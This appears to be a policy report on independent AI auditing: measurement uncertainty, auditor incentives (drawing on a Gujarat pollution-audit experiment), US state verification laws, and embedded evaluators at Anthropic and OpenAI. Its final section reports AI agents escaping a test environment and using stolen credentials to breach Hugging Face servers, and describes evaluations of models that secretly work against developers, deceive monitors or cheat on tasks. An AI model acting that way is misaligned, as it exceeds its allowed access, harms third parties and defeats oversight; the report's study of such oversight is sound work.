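If the causes are independent, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 2.83, or about 5.6 points, more than three times what the auditor would have reported. Asking 8,000 questions instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only to 5.3 points, while halving the effect of wording, perhaps by asking each question in several ways, would reduce it to 4.4. There is a good argument for publicly funding the research behind such figures, because no single client has much reason to pay for results that every other lab could then use.

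NPL has some experience with AI that suits this approach. One of its scientists, James Adams, supports police use of facial recognition by testing how performance varies between demographic groups. In those tests, the tester knows who is in each photograph, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's advice is "misleading" is partly a matter of judgement, and metrology cannot change that. A reference method may also need to be validated again whenever chatbots start to fail in new ways.

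The centre is at an early stage, and in September it was still asking for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Its published targets are modest: at least three research outputs a year, plus a few collaborative projects and events. Papers that no lab uses would still count towards the research target, so the number of labs that adopt NPL's methods would be a more informative measure.

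In January, NPL said its chief executive wants the centre to be an "independent national resource". The government pays for it, so it doesn't depend on developers for its basic funding. However, the contract also includes helping companies develop, validate and verify AI assurance products, which could create the same conflict as UMass Chan's work with Red Cell. NPL is probably large enough to assign development and validation to different people.

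### Credentials before methods

Two months before the roadmap, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) published *Going pro?*, a study of whether to professionalise AI assurance. The study, done for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, drew on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in assurance, model evaluation, technical standards, and training or certification.

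Interviewees broadly agreed that the field exists to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that this takes technical knowledge, an understanding of law, and experience of managing risk. Few people have all three, so most interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists. This is awkward for a scheme that certifies individuals, because a buyer needs to know whether the team covers the work, and five people with the same certificate may all lack the same skill.

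The interviewees disagreed, however, about what assurance professionals should do. Some, especially those from finance, thought "audit" should have a precise meaning, with fixed standards and consequences. Others used the word because clients understood it. Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that everyone would call AI assurance, and no shared view of best practice. Interviewees also disagreed about who should issue credentials, and some felt that standards can limit an assessment as well as make it consistent.

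Groves and colleagues still favour professionalisation, because companies have little evidence for judging assurance providers and common norms would give them some. They also argue against waiting, because people are already using AI in hospitals and banks, whether or not anyone knows the best way to assess it. They recommend modular certificates, so that an auditor of lending models and an evaluator of chatbots could qualify separately, and institutions that can adapt as the evidence improves.

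This position is reasonable, but the evidence for the benefits is weaker than the evidence for the confusion. Fifteen interviews can show that practitioners disagree, but not that certified practitioners would do better work, and most of the interviewees came from occupations that would gain status or business from a recognised profession. The claim has also become slightly less cautious since the paper was published. The paper says that a professionalised industry "may demonstrate trustworthiness", but at the consortium's launch Groves said the institute's research had found that it "will help" developers do so.

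Groves and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call an auditor hired by the developer "second-party". By that definition, much of the market that the government wants to expand isn't third-party. A certificate would show the council that an auditor is qualified, but the council would still need to ask who hired them.

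Logan's comparison with medicine supports both sides. Britain began registering doctors in 1858, when many of their treatments were useless or harmful. The register helped patients avoid outright impostors, but it also gave official standing to doctors who were confidently wrong. Similarly, a council might stop asking how a chatbot test works once it has seen that the tester is certified.

The British timetable makes this more likely. The consortium should produce a skills framework and a registration process by the end of its first year, in June 2027. NPL's contract runs until March 2030, so the framework is due almost three years before the centre finishes its planned work on methods. The consortium can reduce the risk by certifying people only in work that already has an established basis for an exam. Management-system auditing qualifies, since the auditor works from a published standard.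 Running a fixed accuracy test and reporting its uncertainty could probably follow fairly soon. For open-ended red teaming, the consortium could record people's experience in a register and hold them to a code of conduct, but an exam would have to wait until the right answers are known.

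## American proposals to license, fund and assign auditors

The company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to one who doesn't. Being on a British register wouldn't remove this pressure. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) records a concern among people who advised the US government on AI that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them.

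The arrangement also puts careful auditors at a disadvantage, because three weeks of testing costs more than three days and the client gets a report either way. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules to protect careful firms from careless ones that undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under a White House accord on AI. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if rules kept cheaper competitors out. Both writers have an interest in such rules, but a large experiment in another industry suggests that the problem is real.

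### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater.

Gujarat already had most of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

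Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
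2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

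The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an invented number attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

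The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though auditors still reported a suspicious number of results just below the limit for smoke particles. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

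About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The drop was almost all in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst cases. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was slightly over. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

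### How far the result carries over to AI

An AI auditor hired by the developer has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by a dye factory. The Gujarat evidence also suggests that licensing alone would not solve the problem, because the dishonest auditors there had licences.

The remedy is harder to copy because Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package and can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay mattered, but the comparison wasn't randomised. If an AI scheme adopted only the central pool, without random assignment or repeat tests, the experiment's 80% result couldn't be assumed to apply. The researchers also raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would willingly pay for strict auditors.

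Repeat tests work only when there is a right answer to compare the results with. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment. A second lab could likewise ask a frozen copy of the housing chatbot the same 2,000 questions, but it couldn't repeat two weeks of red teaming and expect the same list of attacks. It would probably be better to base a red team's accuracy pay on whether it finds faults planted in the system.

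AI auditors also need much longer to learn what they are examining. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Three years with one frontier developer might be sensible, though the auditors could become too friendly with its staff in that time.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory. Without a comparable threat, a developer might not act on a truthful report about its model.

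### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment appeared on September 28, 2026. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, asks for a federal body to stand between developers and auditors. It would:

- oversee AI auditing firms on the government's behalf
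- accredit auditors against minimum standards
- collect fees from developers that opt in, and use them to support auditors, including new firms
- assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary

The clearinghouse would assign auditors to developers, whereas Singapore's programme and CREST's let a developer pick any accredited firm. Assigning auditors would also go further than American financial auditing does. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies, but the companies still hire their own auditors.

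The memo compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply vouch for their own products. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under public supervision instead of government testers because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to their clearinghouse, since an administration that can pressure an agency's testers can also pressure the officials who accredit and assign private auditors.

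### Following the fees

This example uses an invented fee formula and figures to show how the money would move. Four developers join the clearinghouse, and each pays 0.05% of its yearly AI revenue. Each audit costs $1.5 million.

| Developer | AI revenue | Fee | Audits | Cost of its audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $10.0 million | 3 | $4.5 million |
| B | $8 billion | $4.0 million | 2 | $3.0 million |
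| C | $1.6 billion | $0.8 million | 1 | $1.5 million |
| D | $0.4 billion | $0.2 million | 1 | $1.5 million |
| Total | $30 billion | $15.0 million | 7 | $10.5 million |

The pool has $4.5 million left after paying for the audits. The clearinghouse spends a third on accrediting and assigning labs, a third on grants to new labs, and a third on repeat tests. If repeat tests cost as much as the originals, $1.5 million would pay to repeat about 14% of them, less than the 20% in Gujarat.

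Developer A then finishes a model that needs testing for biological and cyber risks. Of the six accredited labs, two aren't accredited for biological risks and a third advises A on safety, so the clearinghouse draws lots among the other three and picks a university lab. It pays the university $1.5 million in fixed instalments. If the university adds 50% to direct costs for overheads, the lab has $1 million to spend, enough for four researchers at $200,000 each and $200,000 of computing.

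A can't dismiss the lab or withhold its money, and the lab doesn't need to please A to get its next assignment. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, though the researchers might still hope for jobs at A.

The scheme is voluntary, and A has a reason to leave because it pays $10 million for audits worth $4.5 million. If A leaves, the fees fall to $5 million. Even if the clearinghouse cuts its other spending in proportion, it has only $3.5 million for four audits, or $875,000 each. B is then paying $4 million for audits worth $1.75 million and may well leave next. Charging every developer the same amount per audit would remove the subsidy, but D would then pay $2.1 million, more than 0.5% of its revenue, while A would pay about 0.03%. A compulsory levy would keep developers in the pool better than an opt-in fee.

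Competitors that share a fund may also face antitrust risk. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests reducing this risk by having an independent organisation run the fund, as the Meridian Institute did for an earlier AI Safety Fund. The plan would also require assessors to have a track record in red teaming and strong internal security.

Public money avoids both difficulties, and New York's centre relies on donors and the state. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded lab that an outside organisation would run for the Department of Commerce. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The lab could pay its staff more than civil servants earn, which matters because AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most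 government salaries. But the lab would also help promote American AI exports, which would sit awkwardly with any duty to report that an American model is dangerous.

### Licensed verifiers

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a rival model in which the developer still chooses its auditor. The government sets the outcomes that AI products should achieve and licenses expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether products achieve them. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists what developers might get in return: an advantage over competitors, protection from lawsuits, and insurance.

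California's Senate Bill 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Legislators replaced that text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI systems, then rewrote the plan several times (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

The first AI version of the bill made certification an affirmative defence. If a certified AI system recommended the wrong dose of a drug and the injured patient sued, the developer could have escaped liability by proving that the system was certified at the time of the injury. A later version created a rebuttable presumption, so the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the patient produced evidence that it hadn't.

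The bill stalled in 2025. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, said a refined version would follow with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. If a patient sues, the developer can show the jury that it had an audit, but the jury can give the audit little weight.

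The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and when they lose the designation. Developers don't have to use an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

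CalMatters also shows that the definition of a "covered AI audit" changed. An earlier version of the bill defined it as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and other qualities. The final law defines it as a check on the developer's "internal controls, processes, or systems". An IVO must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but a covered audit could closely resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't require anyone to test the model.

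A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits from that date, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected separate Californian standards to add to a patchwork of rules. To limit this risk, SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable.

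### The other states

Virginia acted before California but did less. As introduced, its bill would have created a framework for organisations that wanted to become IVOs, according to Legilist's *HB 797* (2026). The law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed only directs a legislative commission to evaluate such a framework. Fathom (2026) called it "landmark" legislation, which is generous because the law doesn't license anyone or protect developers from lawsuits.

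Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot programme, Fathom announced the next day. Fathom's Lauren Wilson asked an Ohio House committee to support another voluntary framework and compared verification to a "green check" on a product, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*. She wanted market incentives to reward companies that meet a higher standard of care.

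| Bill | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate IVOs | Signed September 2026, in force from January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors | Signed September 2026, registry due by January 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Orders a study of IVOs | Signed April 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Includes a voluntary IVO pilot | Through the legislature in May 2026, governor's signature unconfirmed |
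| Ohio HB 628 | Would create a voluntary IVO framework | Committee hearing held, no vote confirmed |

Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Compulsory audits guarantee demand for auditors, but Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and were still unreliable. If developers can choose their auditors, requiring an audit gives them even more reason to choose a lenient one.

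### Would verifiers compete on rigour or leniency?

Fathom argues that competition between IVOs leads to "a race to the top on evaluations". For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic tool might trust one verifier's reports more than another's, so developers would pay more for the stricter verifier. Research by Duflo and colleagues gives this argument a little support, as they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

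But it wasn't nearly enough to keep that market honest. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Developers can benefit from shopping around even if every verifier is honest. Suppose the housing chatbot's true accuracy in Spanish is 87%, and the city requires 90%. In the uncertainty budget for the chatbot's Spanish test, one lab's result had a standard uncertainty of 2.83 percentage points. If errors follow a normal distribution, an honest lab will measure the chatbot's accuracy at 90% or more about 14.5% of the time. A developer that hires five labs, each with its own questions and graders, has a 54% chance (1 − 0.855⁵) of getting at least one pass. It can then publish that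 report and withhold the other four.

SB 813 wouldn't prevent developers from shopping for a favorable audit. The bill would require independent verification organizations (IVOs) to report every year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but not to publish the results of individual audits. California could stop most of the shopping by making IVOs register each audit before they start it, or stop it more directly by assigning IVOs to developers at random.

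Insurers may be the best hope for getting verifiers to compete on strictness. An insurer that covers the developer loses money if a lenient verifier misses a fault, so it has good reason to find out which verifiers are strict. To do so, it needs enough claims to learn from, which it may not have for rare disasters.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for auditors. The two American models are compatible, because a state could license verifiers, as Fathom wants, and have a clearinghouse assign them.

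### Too few auditors

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. In AI, a clearinghouse might find only two labs able to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. If one already works for the developer, only the other can be assigned, and the choice is no longer random.

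According to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the auditing non-profit AVERI, said at a congressional briefing in December 2025 that the board overseeing American financial auditors employs about 800 people, probably more than work in all of AI assurance. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the 524 AI assurance companies that the British government counted in Britain alone, but it seems plausible if he meant only people who can examine advanced models.

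Proponents reply that independent assessors already exist and will hire more people once they are paid for the work. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Eticas, told the briefing that demand had grown over the past year. The clearinghouse's grants to new auditors would also help. But even with funding, evaluators need more than a year to become experienced, and AI companies want to hire the same people. If a government makes audits compulsory before there are enough auditors, the audits will probably be rushed or delayed.

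### Reasons to join, and reasons to stay out

Even in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to file could lose its water and electricity, only about 70% of the plants in the study filed a report in a given year. Some had closed or changed products, and others seem to have risked the penalty. A voluntary scheme for AI can't impose penalties, so it has to offer participants some benefit.

SB 813 no longer gives developers much reason to hire an IVO. A developer that does so pays for the audit, exposes its internal procedures and risks a bad report that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it. In return it gets evidence that a jury may ignore. Fathom itself concedes in its account of the briefing that incentives are the "central challenge", because existing ones discourage companies from taking part.

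Restoring the legal shield would attract more developers, but it would also make lenient verification more harmful. Under the early version of SB 813, an injured patient could have lost in court because a verifier had carelessly certified the AI system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". California was probably right to drop the shield while developers still choose their verifiers. A presumption of reasonable care would be easier to defend if a neutral body assigned the verifier and published the result.

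Government purchasing is a safer incentive than protection from lawsuits. If California bought chatbots only from developers with a report from an independent verification organization (IVO), developers would have a reason to join, and injured people would keep their right to sue.

### Who might capture the scheme

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. SB 813 gives AI companies a way to gain such control, because the working groups that help the state choose its standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. The groups must also include AI safety experts, and standards written without engineers might be unworkable. But unlike a tenants' group, developers can afford to send people to every meeting.

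SB 813 is voluntary and places no burden on OpenAI, so the company's support for it may also look suspicious. But Xinhua reports that OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, which would burden the company.

Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI labs. It also defends its model by pointing out that elected governments set the outcomes and can revoke a verifier's licence. That threat works only if the state is willing to carry it out. Gujarat's regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but it distrusted their reports so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

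The clearinghouse could be captured in a different way. Although no single developer could punish a strict lab, the members could together punish a strict clearinghouse by leaving. Its director would know that a harsh report on developer A might cost the pool two thirds of its income.

### Could a university lab take part?

SB 813 names academic institutions among the organisations that can be AI auditors, so a university could apply to become an IVO without setting up a company. In Singapore, it would probably have to set one up. The university would need enough technical staff, a plan for managing conflicts of interest, and independence from the companies it assessed. Ordinary research on a public model seems to fall outside the registry law, which covers only audits done for a third party to check controls required by state law.

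A university may find it difficult to show that it is independent as a whole, because a developer that gives its AI lab no money might be paying for a new building elsewhere on campus. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 letter from evaluators, sets a stricter test than SB 813. It calls for organisations working inside frontier companies to have no other significant commercial business with those companies. Many leading computer science departments could struggle to meet that condition.

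Liability is probably a bigger obstacle. NTIA suggested that independent evaluation may require exposing auditors to liability and protecting researchers from it, but a university lab that does audits is both an auditor and a researcher. SB 813 creates no liability solely for failing to follow one of its standards, but it also gives auditors no immunity.

In the invented example, the university lab received $1 million for its direct costs. If there is a 0.5% chance that the audit leads to a $200 million judgment against the university, the expected loss is also $1 million, and the university's lawyers would be right to refuse the work on those terms. A clearinghouse could solve this by using money from the pool to insure its labs or by capping what they owe, provided that a lab guilty of fraud or gross carelessness lost the protection. The university could also put the lab in a separate legal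 entity, but that entity might not have the money to compensate a victim.

Universities already run much larger operations for the federal government. The California Institute of Technology manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both centers have permanent staff and long contracts, which most university AI labs lack.

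A smaller lab might do better to copy Gujarat's engineering colleges. They had the equipment and experience to repeat the auditors' measurements, but the rules barred them from auditing that class of plant, so they didn't compete with the audit firms they checked. A university lab could do the same for a clearinghouse by rerunning a random fifth of the tests reported by commercial auditors. It wouldn't need sales staff or developers as clients, and a doctoral student could learn a lot from finding out why two labs got different results.

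## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A university lab that reruns an auditor's tests needs only the tested model and the auditor's questions. But an AI system can also do damage during development. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to Chan's Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

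Apollo, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outsiders should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It was trying to become one of these "embedded evaluators" when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still good, because much of the danger depends on things an outsider can't see from a public chatbot, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every model its own staff use.

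Embedded evaluators need no licence, and no law entitles them to access. The company chooses them and grants them access by agreement.

### METR's six people at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, what it calls employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, October 15, 2026). The six team members received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026).

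Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

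The redactions may not be narrow in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment may have begun under older terms, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic is ignoring its promise of narrow redactions.

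METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, because readers know where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outside researchers can't give a second opinion on this evidence, even though second opinions are most useful when evidence is ambiguous.

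Anthropic didn't stop METR from disagreeing with it, as a company with a veto might well have done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the finding that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's work led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

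Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the access began. Gyges answered no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself provided the evidence of closeness, disclosing that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisor. However, the November reports do suggest that METR will say unwelcome things while embedded.

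### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak's job as a safety researcher at OpenAI included talking to METR. By October 2, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and there were reports that somebody may have shared sensitive material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

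On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan notes that the company was no more specific.

The researchers describe the dismissals differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason but gave no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from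 disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but told it something OpenAI's policies didn't allow, or OpenAI may have interpreted a vague policy too broadly to remove people it found troublesome. OpenAI's account would be easier to judge if it published the rule it says they broke, without the sensitive material.

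Embedded evaluators have a problem in either case. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that somebody switched off a safety monitor over a weekend. The engineer has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over sensitive information, at least one of them apparently over contact with METR. The engineer may not know what was permitted, so saying nothing is the safe choice.

### OpenAI's four agreements

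In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access." The company announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Money from OpenAI |
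|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Unclear |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then probably its monitoring | None, apart from free use of models |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | None, apart from computing, equipment and workspace |
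| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has been the most open about its terms. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more, but OpenAI decides what to grant. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to list the requests that OpenAI approved and refused, and says that the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-level access.

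Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction seems more damaging, because the point of working inside the company is to see models that the public can't. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its monitors and the released models weren't, its public report would be reassuring because it would have to omit the deception.

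Even if the public doesn't see the full report, it goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

Apollo has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, and plans two public reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

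Apollo's rules on conversations are stricter. If the engineer in the example told Apollo about the disabled monitor, Apollo couldn't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This rule is reasonable, because engineers misremember things and a published rumour could do real harm. But OpenAI must also approve in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so OpenAI would know about the engineer's conversation before it properly began.

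Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

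METR's agreement is narrower in scope but gives it more freedom. METR sets its own priorities for the training run it examines and can sample versions of the model from different points in training. It already knows the company fairly well. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system and reported several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

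Goodfire differs from the other three. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may be the most useful of the four for making models safer, but a buyer or regulator shouldn't count it as an outside audit.

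### Who pays, and who can end it

METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted money from an AI company, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It acknowledges on its website that it uses a lot of free model access from the companies. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would fund New York's centre for several years at the level of its known private funding, and it would let METR stay open if it lost Anthropic's goodwill.

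Accenture, by contrast, has the familiar conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation and admits that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have difficulty meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but an individual Accenture partner might depend on it if their bonus comes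 from the contract.

At OpenAI, only the payments to Apollo and Goodfire are uncertain. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result. A takeover offer may be the larger conflict of interest for Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the idea down. That is a good sign for its independence, though Goodfire may attract another offer.

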